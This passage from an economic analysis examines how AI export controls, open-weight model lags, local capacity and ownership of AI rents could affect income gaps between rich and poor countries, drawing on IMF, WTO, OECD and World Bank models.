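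Exchange rates also affect the income gap. AI makes American services such as health and education cheaper relative to other goods, and in the model this lowers the real value of the dollar, most of all against the currencies of poorer countries. Comparing incomes at market exchange rates would therefore show a smaller American lead than the output figures do. The cheaper dollar also makes American exports more competitive, which puts countries that compete with them at a disadvantage.

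### When poorer countries lose half their access

In a second scenario, which uses the high case, Cerutti and colleagues cut access to 0.5 in emerging and low-income countries but leave it at 1 in advanced economies and China. After ten years, output gains in the restricted countries average about one percentage point less than with full access. Emerging economies lose somewhat more than low-income ones because their higher exposure and preparedness gave them more to gain. The US gain barely changes and is now more than three times that of low-income countries.

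A loss of one percentage point is about a third of what these countries stood to gain, but it has little effect on the income gap. If a rich country has six times the income per person of a poor one, and AI raises incomes by 5.4% in the rich country and 2.7% in the poor one, the ratio rises from 6.0 to about 6.16. If restricted access cuts the poor country's gain to 1.75%, which is consistent with the IMF results, the ratio rises to about 6.21 instead. Restriction then accounts for roughly a quarter of the widening, and AI would have caused the rest even with unrestricted access.

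These results all depend on an access value of 0.5, which Cerutti and colleagues assumed rather than estimated. Their paper came out in April 2025, shortly before the United States dropped the AI Diffusion Rule, so 0.5 probably understates most third countries' legal access. If the loss is roughly proportional to the shortfall in access, a poor country with an access value of 0.9 would lose only about 0.2 percentage points over ten years.

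A single number also leaves out differences between users. A rural clinic might get nearly everything it needs from a model two years behind the best, while a company designing new drugs might get very little of what it needs. The right value for a whole economy depends on how many of its users are like the clinic.

#### How far better preparation could help

In a third scenario, poorer countries have full access, and preparedness in each group rises to the level of its best-prepared member. The index goes from 0.38 to 0.48 in low-income countries, from 0.50 to 0.63 in emerging Asia and from 0.50 to 0.59 in the other emerging economies. The gap with rich countries narrows but remains large. In a World Trade Organization model, Bekkers, Humphreys and colleagues (2025) also vary how far less-prepared economies catch up.

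Better preparation is a poor substitute for access in the IMF formula. Raising the preparedness index from 0.38 to 0.48 increases the TFP gain by about a quarter, while halving access halves it. A low-income country that raised its score this much but lost half its access would have only about 63% of its original gain. To fully offset the lost access, it would have to double its score to around 0.70, which is France's score.

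#### What the scenario leaves out

The limited-access scenario measures harm to third countries but cannot show how restrictions affect a rival bloc, because it assumes that China, the main target of American export controls, keeps full access.

The same formula gives a rough estimate for the missing case. With output-weighted exposure of 0.41 and preparedness of 0.64, China's TFP gain in the high case is about 2.2%. An access value of 0.5 would cut it to 1.1%. The lost productivity would be nearly twice that of a low-income country, because China is better placed to use AI. This is only the first step of the calculation, and it ignores how China would respond and how its lower productivity would affect its trading partners.

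### Benefiting from AI that other countries use

A country without advanced AI can still buy cheaper goods and services from countries that have it. If this benefit is large, restrictions matter less for incomes than they seem to.

*AI Meets Trade* (Filippucci, Gal and colleagues, 2026) uses a trade model of 76 economies to estimate that AI will add between 0.1 and 0.95 percentage points a year to growth in real income per person in OECD and G20 countries over the next decade. The estimate assumes that AI spreads about as fast as computers and the internet did. In some of the countries with lower adoption, up to half of the income gain comes from productivity gains abroad.

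*Global trade linkages and the cross-country distribution of the gains from AI* tests a harsher scenario, in which one country at a time uses no AI while all the others do. The median OECD country then gains only about 0.03 percentage points a year, or about 0.3% over a decade.

The gain is this small because cheaper imports also bring tougher competition. Suppose AI lets foreign software companies cut their prices by 10%. An Irish manufacturer that buys software benefits, but an Irish software company whose costs haven't fallen as much either loses customers or has to pay its workers less to match the lower price. Filippucci and colleagues find the worst losses of this kind in small open economies such as Ireland and Luxembourg, in countries that specialise in exposed services, such as Britain and Israel, and among commodity exporters.

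This is the closest any of these models comes to an access value of 0, although the modellers switch off AI use without considering why a country isn't using it. The result applies less clearly to the poorest countries, since most countries in the sample are rich. A country that exports almost no software or insurance has few software or insurance companies to lose. If a restriction covered a whole region, each country's neighbours would fall behind too, so it would face fewer stronger competitors nearby.

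Firms can also learn to use AI through trade. Filippucci and colleagues find only modest effects when they base the strength of this learning on the spread of patents. When they deliberately make it about six times as strong, Mexico's gains roughly triple and those of Chile, Costa Rica and Colombia rise by 40% to 90%, but the ranking of countries hardly changes. This learning matters much more in the leading model of a world divided into two blocs.

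### When the world splits into two blocs

In *The Impact of Geopolitical Conflicts on Trade, Growth, and Innovation*, Góes and Bekkers (2023) ask what would happen if an Eastern and a Western bloc almost stopped trading with each other. They sort ten regions into the blocs by how similarly their governments vote in the UN General Assembly. China, Russia, India and much of the rest of Asia and Africa form the Eastern bloc, while the United States, Europe, Japan and Latin America are in the Western bloc.

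Standard trade models assume that a country's technology doesn't depend on what it buys. In these models, a split between blocs mostly makes people pay more for goods that others could have made more cheaply. Góes and Bekkers add a second effect, which is that companies learn less from imports. Companies copy or improve on the designs of the parts and machines they buy from abroad, so a factory that loses its best foreign suppliers pays more today and its own products improve more slowly for years afterwards.

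In a simple version with two countries and one industry, the rate at which new ideas reach a country is proportional to

h^0.56 × A^0.44 + (1 − h)^0.56 × B^0.44

where h is the share of inputs that it buys at home, A is the productivity of its own producers and B is the productivity of its foreign suppliers. The exponents come from a diffusion parameter, 0.44, that Góes and Bekkers chose because it best reproduced actual growth rates between 2004 and 2019.

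Suppose a rich country's producers score 10 and a poor country's score 1, and each country buys 20% of its inputs from the other. For the poor country, the formula gives 0.88 + 1.12, or about 2.0. If trade stops, that falls to 1.0, which halves the flow of new ideas. The rich country's figure falls only from 2.84 to 2.75, or about 3%. A split therefore slows later innovation far more in the poorer country, even though both lose the same share of their trade.

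In the full model, Góes and Bekkers raise the cost of trade between the blocs until that trade falls by 98%. They compare total real income over the years to 2040 with what it would have been without the split. The median loss is about 4% for regions in the Western bloc (range 1% to 8%) and about 10.5% for those in the Eastern bloc (range 8% to 12%). In a shorter summary of the work, they put the global loss at about 5%.

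India accounts for much of the contrast. Its losses are 1% to 2% when technology stays fixed, but 7% to 10% once the flow of ideas is included, depending on how severe the barriers are. Russia loses about the same in both cases, because it started richer and bought fewer Western inputs. In Western countries innovation hardly slows, and nearly all of the loss comes directly from reduced trade.

These losses would widen the gap much more than the IMF scenario does. If Western incomes fall by 4% and Eastern incomes by 10.5%, the ratio of Western to Eastern incomes rises by about 7%. However, the medians count each region equally, and the Eastern bloc has only four regions.

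The diffusion parameter may be unreliable because Góes and Bekkers fitted it to years when many poor countries grew quickly, using a model in which ideas spread only through imported inputs. They acknowledge that China grew faster than their model projects, possibly because of industrial policy, education or better institutions. If such policies also explain part of the growth that the model attributes to trade, losing foreign inputs would reduce incomes by less than the headline estimates.

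### Countries that trade with both sides

Góes and Bekkers assign every region to one of two blocs. Many third countries are trying to avoid choosing a bloc, and more recent models show why.

*Geoeconomic fragmentation and the role of non-aligned countries* (Baur, Dorn and colleagues, 2025) adds a neutral group of countries. It raises tariffs between the blocs by 25 percentage points and doubles the other barriers, which cuts direct trade between the blocs by over 90%. Neutral countries can still trade with everyone, so they replace some of the goods that the blocs used to sell each other, especially manufactures. Their output of computers and electronics rises by about 15%.

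*Geoeconomic Fragmentation in a Multi-Country GVC Model* (Serfaty and Stumpner, 2026) finds the same pattern with a milder shock, a 20% rise in the cost of trade between the blocs. Real incomes fall by 0.5% in the Western bloc and 1.1% in the Eastern bloc. Neutral countries gain 0.1% on average, and only four of the 44 lose.

| Change in real income | Stays neutral (Baur and colleagues) | Joins the West (Baur and colleagues) | Joins the East (Baur and colleagues) | Stays neutral, milder shock (Serfaty and Stumpner) |
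|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mexico | +0.7% | −1.1% | −7.2% | +0.12% |
| India | +0.7% | −1.5% | −2.2% | +0.05% |
| Brazil | +0.1% | −1.1% | −1.9% | +0.03% |
| Saudi Arabia | +2.4% | +2.2% | −14.1% | +0.06% |

Third countries can gain from rivalry if they stay neutral, but the gains are small. Baur and colleagues find an average gain of 0.2% across the neutral group, compared with losses of 2.0% if the group joins the West and 6.1% if it joins the East. The gains go mainly to countries with factories that can replace Chinese or Western ones. Farming and mining in the neutral group shrink by 0.8%, so a country that mostly exports crops or minerals may gain nothing.

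The estimated effect on Vietnam's income depends heavily on which bloc it is assigned to. Baur and colleagues put it in the Eastern bloc because it voted against suspending Russia from the UN Human Rights Council in 2022, and find that its real income falls by 12.3%. Serfaty and Stumpner treat it as neutral and find a gain of 0.56%, among the largest in their results. Part of the difference comes from the size of the shocks, but when Serfaty and Stumpner moved the neutral countries into the Eastern bloc, Vietnam lost about 2.5% in a tariff war.

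Serfaty and Stumpner conclude that the blocs are unstable, since many members would be better off leaving. If countries had to choose a side, the Western bloc would have the advantage because it is bigger, and in their simulation it eventually attracts every neutral country.

Neither model includes effects on innovation, and these could easily outweigh a gain of a few tenths of a per cent. In Góes and Bekkers, Latin America's losses are 100% to 150% larger if it belongs to the Eastern bloc instead of the Western one, almost entirely because it learns less from its suppliers. A neutral country would keep both sets of suppliers and avoid this extra loss, at least for ordinary goods.

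Staying neutral is harder in advanced AI than in manufacturing. A Mexican factory can replace a Chinese one without US permission, but a data centre that serves both blocs needs chips that the United States may withhold because it serves both. Doing business with both blocs makes neutrality profitable, but it can also reduce a country's access to AI. Malaysia, for example, gains 2.1% as a neutral country in Baur and colleagues' model, but it is also among the countries whose companies now need a licence for advanced American chips.

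### From trade barriers to AGI

Export controls on AI cover a few products, whereas in models of rival blocs the barriers apply to all products. Góes and Bekkers also modeled a split in electronic equipment alone, which is much closer to a ban on chips. Losses in that case range from 0.4% to 1.9%, compared with 8% to 12% for the Eastern regions in a complete split.

The electronics figure could still be too low for AI. The model uses trade data from 2014, when companies bought almost no AI from abroad, so the losses reflect what people learned from imported phones and circuit boards. AI can help with design, accounting and research in almost any industry, and losing access to it might slow innovation in all of them.

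The estimate could also be too high, because the model leaves out some ways that knowledge about AI spreads. Engineers read published papers, download open-weight models and train new models on the outputs of restricted ones. None of this requires importing equipment from the other bloc, though a country still needs enough computing power to use what it learns.

A weakness of the IMF model in particular is that Cerutti and colleagues allow no foreign ownership of companies and assume that countries gain productivity from AI without paying foreign suppliers for it. In reality, a Nigerian bank that uses an American AI model sends part of its gain to the United States as fees. Low-income countries would therefore keep less of the benefit of full access than the results imply, and losing that access would reduce their incomes by less. The United States would also lose revenue from the customers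 it excluded, which the scenario leaves out.

The most serious problem with these estimates is that AGI could raise productivity far more than the gains they are based on. Even in the IMF's high case, the gains are only about as large as information technology's contribution to American productivity between 1995 and 2006. Filippucci and colleagues exclude AGI from their main estimates and treat it as a separate possibility, with faster and accelerating growth.

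If the American productivity gain in the IMF formula were ten times as large, at 43%, low-income countries would gain about 12% with full access and 6% with half. The ratio of American to low-income productivity would then rise by about 28% with full access and 35% with half. In the ordinary high case, halving access adds less than one percentage point to that rise. The formula was not meant for changes as large as 43%, so these numbers are illustrative and not a forecast.

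More capable AI could also make restricted access more harmful to low-income countries. The restrictions modelled by the IMF do them relatively little harm, partly because few of their workers have jobs that AI can affect. If AGI, perhaps combined with robots, became as useful on farms and building sites as in offices, their exposure to AI would approach the American level. With equal exposure, low-income countries would gain about 2.0% in productivity even if the American gain stayed at the original 4.3%, and halving their access would reduce their gain by 1.0 percentage point instead of 0.6.

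## Whether open models and local capacity can close the gap

Restricting a country's access to the best AI does serious harm only if the alternatives are much worse and the country would have used the best AI well. There are reasons to doubt both conditions. Anyone can download an open-weight model that is a few months behind the leaders. In the poorest countries, shortages of electricity, schooling and money limit the use of AI more than any export rule does. If this is right, most of the growth in the gap would happen even without rivalry between the blocs.

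### How far open models are behind

In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka (2026) measured the gap in days. For each open-weight model, he found the first day on which a publicly available closed model had scored at least as well on an index of general ability. On 3 December 2026, the leading open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese laboratory Moonshot. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same score 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

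The lag grows by a day every day until a better open model comes out. Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind when Moonshot released its weights on 4 November. *Open-weight models*, by the research group Epoch AI, uses a different index and gives similar average lags of about three months in October 2025 and four months between January and May 2026.

Open models are further behind in some fields. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, an October 2026 analysis for Epoch AI, found that the best open-weight model for cybersecurity, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.AI, was about six to seven months behind closed models. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) put GLM-5.3's predecessor four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten months for earlier open models. On a test of professional work such as reports and analysis, Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI*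 (2026) gives Fable 5 a 92-point lead over Kimi K3 in Elo, a rating system from chess. This means that graders would prefer Fable 5's work about 63% of the time.

The true lag is probably longer than these figures suggest, because companies have stronger models they haven't released. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan et al., 2026) warns against judging models of different generations by a single set of tests, since every test reflects what mattered when it was written. It still concludes that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do much of the coding and agent work behind Anthropic's commercial success.

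A steady lag of a few months costs a country little. In the IMF's high case, AI adds about 0.5% a year to American output. If a country with otherwise equal prospects always got the same tools three months late, its output would be about 0.1% lower than with immediate access. A nine-month lag would lower its output by about 0.4%, or by nearly 4% if AI added 5% a year instead.

### What it takes to run them

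Open-weight models are free to download, but running a large one costs money. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to the investor Tomasz Tunguz, which take up 1.4 terabytes of memory at four bits each. A server with eight of Nvidia's B300 chips has about 2.3 terabytes, enough for the model and its working data. In late November 2026 a B300 cost $7.19 an hour to rent, so renting eight for a year would cost about $500,000. A finance ministry or a large bank could afford that but a district hospital could not, although thousands of users could share one server.

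Smaller models need much less hardware. Mozilla finds that the best open model that fits on one server scores ten points below the overall leader on a common index, and the best that fits on a single chip scores 23 points below. Epoch AI estimated in August 2025 that frontier performance reaches models small enough for a good home computer within a year. Some useful models fit on a phone; for example, farmers in East Africa can photograph a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis without a signal.

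Most users will pay a company to run a model and never run one themselves. This is cheap, but prices don't always fall. In August 2026, the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek raised the price of its models' output to between 2.3 and 4.6 times the old price.

A shortage of skilled staff is another constraint. Mozilla and the research firm SlashData surveyed about 1,400 developers and found that projects using open models were 12 percentage points less likely to reach everyday use than projects using closed ones. More developers complained about computing costs (27%), maintenance (24%) and the difficulty of deployment (23%) than about open models' poor performance (17%). The regional results do not include Africa, where such problems are likely to be worse.

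Open models are therefore more useful for getting around restrictions on models than restrictions on chips. A Malaysian company needs a US licence to buy a server for Kimi K3, but a Kenyan company does not. By late November Nvidia had halted server shipments to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia, according to The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026).

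### Whether US restrictions are slowing Chinese laboratories

Most of the best open models come from China, so restrictions aimed at Chinese laboratories could also reduce what everyone else can download. The US rule of November 2026 limits the computing power these laboratories can rent abroad, and American companies are getting better at stopping distillation. Anthropic said in September that it had intercepted nearly 200 million exchanges linked to suspected distillation by Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.AI.

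Z.AI missed its planned November 2026 release of GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters. An unnamed source cited in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) blamed the delay partly on better defences against distillation and expected the new limits on computing power to push the release into 2027. Moonshot has cancelled a $150 million deal to use Nvidia chips in Indonesia. It expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses foreign computing power entirely.

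If Moonshot were the only supplier of open models and each new model started two months behind the frontier, releasing a model every six months would mean that the lag grew from two months to eight before each new release, averaging five. With a release every twelve months, the lag would average eight months. The eight-month average is close to an internal estimate by DeepSeek researchers, who thought their lag could grow to nine months, from between three and six, if they could no longer distil American models at all.

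Insiders made these predictions about complete cut-offs, but earlier restrictions were partly evaded. Kimi K3.1 Pro came out two weeks before the US rule took effect, so Raschka's three-month figure does not measure the rule's effects. The laboratories are also adapting. In late November Z.AI released GLM-5.4, which has only 750 billion parameters but, according to the company, performs as well as models three or four times its size. If that is true, pressure on Chinese computing power has produced a model that poorer countries can run more cheaply.

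Ergo gives countries a fallback that does not depend on China, but it lags by about six months. A bigger danger is that companies stop releasing their best models openly. The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026) finds that the share of notable new models that are open has fallen steadily since 2020, and warns that today's favourable conditions may not last.

### Who can use AI now

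In some high-income economies two in three people use AI tools, while in many low-income countries only about 5% do, according to UNDP figures from 2025. Nearly 70% of the 1.2 billion AI users at the time lived in developing countries, but those countries have more than 80% of the world's people. Export controls explain little of this difference, because people don't need a licence to use a free chatbot on a phone.

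*AI and the Global Productivity Divide*, an OECD paper by Chaar, Filippucci and colleagues (2025), describes more basic obstacles. In low-income countries, only 47% of people have electricity, about 63% can read, and 4G mobile internet reaches only 17% of the rural population. A $20 monthly ChatGPT subscription costs about a quarter of the average income there, and a chatbot may work badly in the local language. Anthropic's tests in 2025 found that Claude's accuracy was 21% to 54% lower in Yoruba, a major Nigerian language. Young people take up AI faster, but Chaar and colleagues estimate that a younger workforce raises adoption by only 5% to 10%.

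Chaar and colleagues call access to frontier models "a necessary condition" for adopting AI in poorer countries, but their evidence does not show this. They describe cheaper models, including Chinese ones, that score somewhat lower on tests, and an app for banana farmers in Colombia that works largely offline. Adopting AI does require access to a good model, but for many uses it need not be the best one.

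The World Bank advises developing countries to adopt existing AI tools, adapt them to local languages and conditions, and only later try to build advanced AI. Adapting a model costs far less than building one. The Bank estimates that AI could substantially raise productivity in 16.2% of jobs in developing countries, close to the 18.7% in high-income countries. Governments in lower-income countries mostly use AI for tasks such as early warnings and mapping. They rely overwhelmingly on predictive systems, which estimate risks such as flooding from past data and rarely need a frontier language model.

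According to the World Bank, AI adoption among firms in developing countries has surged to match the American rate by one measure but still lags by another. Having fewer jobs suited to AI explains only part of that lag. The gaps are wider for complex uses and between small and large firms, so much of the apparent catch-up may come from simple tasks such as drafting emails. Firms that do not use AI mainly blame cost and a lack of knowledge.

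UNDP is more worried than the World Bank that uneven adoption of AI will widen the gap between rich and poor countries, but they differ mostly in emphasis. Both think the main problem lies in electricity, internet access, skills and institutions, and that governments can fix it. Neither expects AI to close the gap unless governments act.

### Why AI could spread without incomes converging

Even if everyone gets AI, some countries may gain much more from it. *Artificial intelligence and growth in advanced and emerging economies* (2025), a working paper from the Bank for International Settlements, looks for this effect in growth data from 16 industries in 56 economies. If AI helps well-prepared countries more, then industries that depend on knowledge, such as finance, should outgrow others, such as construction, by a wider margin in those countries. Comparing industries within a country filters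 out influences they all share equally, such as a recession.

In the data, emerging economies gain less because they are less prepared and because more of their output comes from industries where AI is less useful. But the study compares only 2022 with 2023, and ChatGPT came out in November 2022, so few firms could have changed how they worked. Something else may have favoured knowledge industries in well-prepared countries that year. The study also measures preparedness with the same IMF index as the IMF's own model, so its support for that model is only partly independent.

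In the IMF working paper *Relative Development and the Intelligence Divide*, Imam and Temple (2026) find that poorer countries have narrowed the gaps in capital and schooling more easily than the gap in productivity. A country can buy the same machines as its richer neighbours and still produce much less with them. They conclude that AI's effect on catch-up growth depends less on access than on a country's capacity to use new knowledge productively.

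One estimate is that the expected time for a country to leave the lowest productivity group is about 65 years if its education and skills are below a certain threshold, and about 25 years if they are above it. If the chance of leaving is the same every year, it is about 1.5% a year below the threshold and 4% above it.

These numbers come from the past, and skills may partly be a proxy for other advantages, such as better government. AI could also change the relationship. Imam and Temple expect it to reinforce existing gaps if it mainly helps skilled workers and capable firms. But it could help countries catch up if it makes learning and adopting new methods easier where both are now hard.

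### The World Trade Organization's scenarios

The WTO's *World Trade Report 2025* (2025) estimates how much difference better capacity could make, using a trade model to project how much AI would raise incomes by 2040 under different assumptions.

| Scenario | Assumption | High-income | Middle-income | Low-income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No catch-up | Poorer economies stay as far behind in digital technology and infrastructure as they are now | 14% | 11% | 8% |
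| Better infrastructure | Digital infrastructure improves in poorer economies | 12% | 12% | 11% |
| Better infrastructure and wider use | Poorer economies close half of the infrastructure gap and also adopt AI more widely | Under 13% | 14% | 15% |

The high-income figure in the last row follows from the other results. The world gains 12% to 13% in every scenario, so if middle- and low-income economies gain more than that, high-income economies must gain less. Catching up therefore changes the distribution of gains much more than the total.

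If people in a rich country start with six times the income of people in a poor one, the ratio rises to 6.33 without catch-up. Better infrastructure prevents most of this widening, limiting the ratio to 6.05. The gap shrinks only if people and firms in poorer economies also use AI more widely, which lowers the ratio to about 5.9 or less.

The catch-up scenarios assume these improvements happen and do not include an estimate of how likely they are. In Sub-Saharan Africa, nearly a third of rural schools lack reliable electricity and more than two-thirds lack dependable internet, according to the World Bank. Imam and Temple's results also suggest that wider use may not raise productivity as much as the WTO's model implies. The three scenarios vary infrastructure and use but not access to AI, so they cannot show what would happen if a country built the infrastructure and then lost access to the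 models or chips it needed.

### When access matters more than capacity

A rural school without electricity gains nothing from permission to use Mythos. A health ministry that wants to predict outbreaks needs good data and a few competent analysts, and can use an open model or a simpler predictive system. Such users are common in low-income countries. Local capacity limits them more than access to frontier models does, so a lag of nine months instead of three hardly matters to them.

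Access matters more to organisations that already have power, skills and money, and whose rivals have better tools. A Brazilian software exporter or an Indian drug company could lose business to an American competitor whose model is six months ahead. Such companies are concentrated in middle-income countries, which also lose somewhat more than low-income ones in the IMF's restricted-access scenario.

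Cybersecurity is a special case because defense depends on how good a defender's tools are compared with the attacker's. Epoch AI's researchers used GLM-5.3 to study security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet sent to users. The model turned them into working attacks on six versions of the browser, for roughly $1,000 each. Any criminal can download that model. A power company that cannot get a stronger closed model has to defend itself with the same tools its attackers have, however skilled its staff are.

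AGI would make it harder for open models to close the gap. Suppose only the strongest models could run whole research projects or businesses, and these tasks brought most of the gains. If open models reached the same ability nine months later, excluded countries would miss nine months of very large gains before they started to catch up. The loss would last longer if early users had by then won the patents and customers, or had used their AI to build better AI and extend their lead. It could become permanent if nobody released an open model of that quality. Even with an open model, a country would need enough chips to run many copies of it, so chip controls would matter more than they do now.

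AGI could also reduce the shortage of skills. A system that spoke good Yoruba, trained staff and set up its own software could do much of the work that poorer countries now lack skilled people to do. This is the hopeful case in Imam and Temple's argument. But access would then matter more in the countries where it now matters least, because a country that lost the system would also lose the skills it had supplied.

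## Who owns AI and how fast others catch up

A country can have full access to AI and still fall further behind. Most of the income from AI may go to whoever owns the models, chips and data centres, and few of those owners live in poor countries. A delay of years in adopting AI also leaves a country further behind when the leaders are growing fast. Both effects are small while AI adds only a few per cent to output over a decade. With AGI, they could be much larger than the losses from restricted access in the IMF model.

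### When wages converge but incomes don't

The Heckscher-Ohlin model, a century-old standard model in trade economics, explains trade by what each country has plenty of. A country with many engineers exports chips, and one where most people left school early exports clothes. Both sell at world prices, so in the model workers with the same level of skill earn the same everywhere, and rich countries are rich only because more of their workers are skilled.

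A simple 2026 version of the model divides the world into a rich North and a poor South and adds AI that can do skilled work. As AI takes over more of this work, skilled labour stops being scarce and its pay falls. Unskilled pay rises, because producing the extra output still requires people to do the unskilled work. The North loses the advantage that made it rich, and average wages in the two regions converge.

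In the model, 80% of AI rents (the owners' income beyond what it costs to keep supplying AI) go to the North. This widens the income gap between North and South by more than converging wages narrow it, though the South does not become poorer.

A simple example with invented numbers reproduces the effect. Suppose the world has 100 people, 80 of them in the South, and AI removes the pay gap between skilled and unskilled workers without changing total wages. AI also creates rents equal to total wages.

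| | North, per person | South, per person | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income before AI | $20,000 | $10,000 | 2.0 |
| Wages after AI | $12,000 | $12,000 | 1.0 |
| AI rents, with 80% going to the North | $48,000 | $3,000 | 16.0 |
| Income after AI | $60,000 | $15,000 | 4.0 |

To keep the income ratio at 2.0, the South would need about 53% of the rents. If rents grew until wages hardly mattered, it would need a share of 4/(4 + R), where R is the income ratio before AI and the 4 comes from the South having four times as many people. With R = 2, that share is two-thirds, roughly the same as in the 2026 model. The South needs such a large share because its rents are divided among many more people.

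The two-thirds figure depends on how much richer the North is at the start. If the North started out six times as rich, the South would need only 40% of the rents to keep the gap from growing. That is still far more than it has, since its share of AI capital is in the low single digits.

### How far to trust the ownership model

The model has no growth or investment, so a country in it can't train engineers or move into better industries. It also treats skill as the only source of income gaps. Research on income gaps between countries attributes roughly half of the difference to skill and the rest to productivity, including the quality of institutions. AI that made skill worthless would therefore close only part of the actual wage gap.

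Wages might not converge if AI makes skilled people more productive instead of replacing them. The IMF's *Machine Intelligence and Human Judgment* (2025) describes a case in which AI produces many suggestions and the best-paid workers are those who can tell which are good. High-value work could then concentrate in places such as American innovation hubs, and the South would fall behind in both wages and rents.

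The model's most important assumption is that the rents last. If many companies offer equally good AI, competition pushes the price down towards the cost of running it, and most of the benefit goes to users, wherever they live. Cheap Chinese open-weight models already put some pressure on American prices. Rivalry between the blocs could strengthen this competition, but it could also remove it, because a country that has to choose one bloc's suppliers can no longer threaten to switch. The rents could also move elsewhere in the supply chain. If anyone can copy an AI model but few companies can make the chips, the chipmakers can charge more.

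Hosting data centres does little to change who owns AI, because a foreign company pays its host country about the same even if the AI in the building becomes ten times as valuable. Some AI rents go to countries other than the United States and China, but *Position* (2026), a paper on taxing AI use, points out that second-tier model companies such as Mistral in France and G42 in the United Arab Emirates are also in wealthy countries.

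Foreign ownership of AI also limits what a country can tax. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) compares an economy that owns its AI, like the United States, with one that pays a foreign owner, like the United Kingdom. The American case has more inequality at home because the rents go to a small group of residents, but a wealth tax can reach them. In the British case, the money leaves the country as licence fees, which a wealth tax can't reach. This would be a bigger problem for a poorer country such as Ghana. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) argues that it makes no difference to a country's residents whether the income they lose goes to foreigners or to an AI that nobody controls.

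### When machines replace cheap labour

The convergence in wages depends on which workers AI replaces. In *Will the AI Revolution Cause a Great Divergence?*, Alonso, Berg and colleagues (2020) first assume that robots, including AI software, replace all kinds of workers, and then that they replace only unskilled ones. Poor countries fall behind in both versions.

Robots save more money where wages are high, so rich countries use more of them. In the model,

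robots per worker in the rich region / robots per worker in the poor region = (rich wage / poor wage)^σ

where σ measures how easily robots replace workers. If wages are ten times as high in the rich region, it has ten times as many robots per worker when σ is 1, and a hundred times as many when σ is 2. Robots then do a larger share of its production, so it gains more when they improve. In data on factory robots from 43 countries, the relationship with wages suggests a σ of about 1.65, although a correlation like this can't establish the true value.

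Alonso and colleagues then double the productivity of robots. When σ is 1, both regions gain equally. When σ is 3, output per person in the rich region rises by about 39% if robots replace all workers and by about 23% if they replace only the unskilled. The poor region gains much less in both cases.

The poor region's output can even fall for a while, because its savers invest in the rich region's robots instead of in factories at home. The income from those robots lets the region consume more than it produces in the long run. If its government kept the money at home, the region would avoid most of the temporary fall but lose nearly all of the long-run gain in consumption. This supports the argument that ownership matters, but the model treats each region as a single household. In a real country, the people whose wages fall would mostly not be the people with money to invest abroad.

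When robots replace only unskilled workers, the goods those workers make also become cheaper. Poor countries export such goods, so they earn less for the same exports, and their output can fall permanently. Alonso and colleagues note that this price effect reverses if robots replace skilled workers, which agrees with the ownership model.

AI is much better at office work than at physical work, so for now it probably competes more with the skills of workers in rich countries. AGI with capable robots could do both kinds of work. In that case, wages in rich and poor countries might converge for some years, then diverge once robots became cheap enough to replace garment workers.

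### Losing the low-wage route to development

Poor countries have become richer mainly by using their cheap labour to make goods for export. *Artificial Intelligence, Globalization, and Strategies for Economic Development* (Korinek and Stiglitz, 2021) describes how South Korea rejected advice to specialise in rice and built factories instead. Exporting simple goods gave it jobs, foreign currency, tax revenue and experience, which it used to move on to more complex products. Much of East Asia did the same. If machines can sew a shirt for less than a worker in Dhaka can, low wages will no longer attract factories to poor countries, and those countries will not gain the experience they need to make more complex products.

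Korinek and Stiglitz show how a technology can make a country poorer even as it makes the world richer. If automation raises world output by 10%, from $100 to $110, but cuts labour's share of income from 60% to 50%, workers' income falls from $60 to $55. A country that earns income only from labour would lose about 8% of it, and world output would have to rise by 20% for that country to break even.

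These losses may not last, because in the simplest long-run version of Korinek and Stiglitz's model, owners invest in more machines until wages rise above their original level. If land or minerals are scarce, however, the gains may go to whoever owns them. AI could also hurt countries that export natural resources by helping factories use less of them, although exporters of rare earths may fare much better than exporters of oil. Korinek and Stiglitz think China has already changed enough to be among the winners.

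A government can tax the winners from automation and compensate the losers within its own country, but no institution can do that between countries. The Argument's *We may miss the sweatshops* notes that rich countries have rarely made large, lasting transfers to poor ones. Korinek and Stiglitz see some hope in agriculture, services and the construction work needed to replace fossil fuels, but none of these has yet matched the record of export manufacturing.

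### How a delay becomes an income gap

The second reason for a wider gap is speed. Suppose a follower's income repeats the leader's path L years later, and the leader's income grows at a rate g. The leader is then ahead by L years of growth:

leader's income / follower's income = (1 + g)^L

The table shows this ratio for a ten-year lag, and for longer lags that a restriction on AI might cause.

| Leader's growth per year | Lag of 10 years | Lag of 11 years | Lag of 13 years |
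|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| 10% | 2.6 | 2.9 | 3.5 |
| 20% | 6.2 | 7.4 | 10.7 |

A restriction that adds three years to the lag raises the ratio between leader and follower by 6% if the leader grows at 2% a year, by 33% at 10% growth, and by 73% at 20%. An export rule that might do little harm in an ordinary decade could therefore do severe harm during an AI boom.

Real countries also start with different incomes. Suppose the leader is six times as rich as the follower and both are growing at 2%. The leader's growth then jumps to 20%, and the follower's does the same ten years later. Over those ten years the income ratio rises from 6 to about 30, and it stays there while both grow at 20%. If the leader's growth later drops back to 2%, the follower has ten more years of fast growth and the ratio returns to 6.

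A delay in getting AI lengthens a country's overall lag only where access is the main obstacle. A country still waiting for reliable electricity loses much less from the delay.

### The divergence after the Industrial Revolution

Britain's income per person was about five times Mali's in 1800 and is about 25 times Mali's today, according to Coefficient Giving's *The Staggering Welfare Consequences of Catch-Up Growth After AI* (2026). The gap grew even though Mali eventually got railways, electricity and telephones. Global inequality has nearly doubled since the early 1800s, according to the Center for Global Development's *A New Industrial Revolution*.

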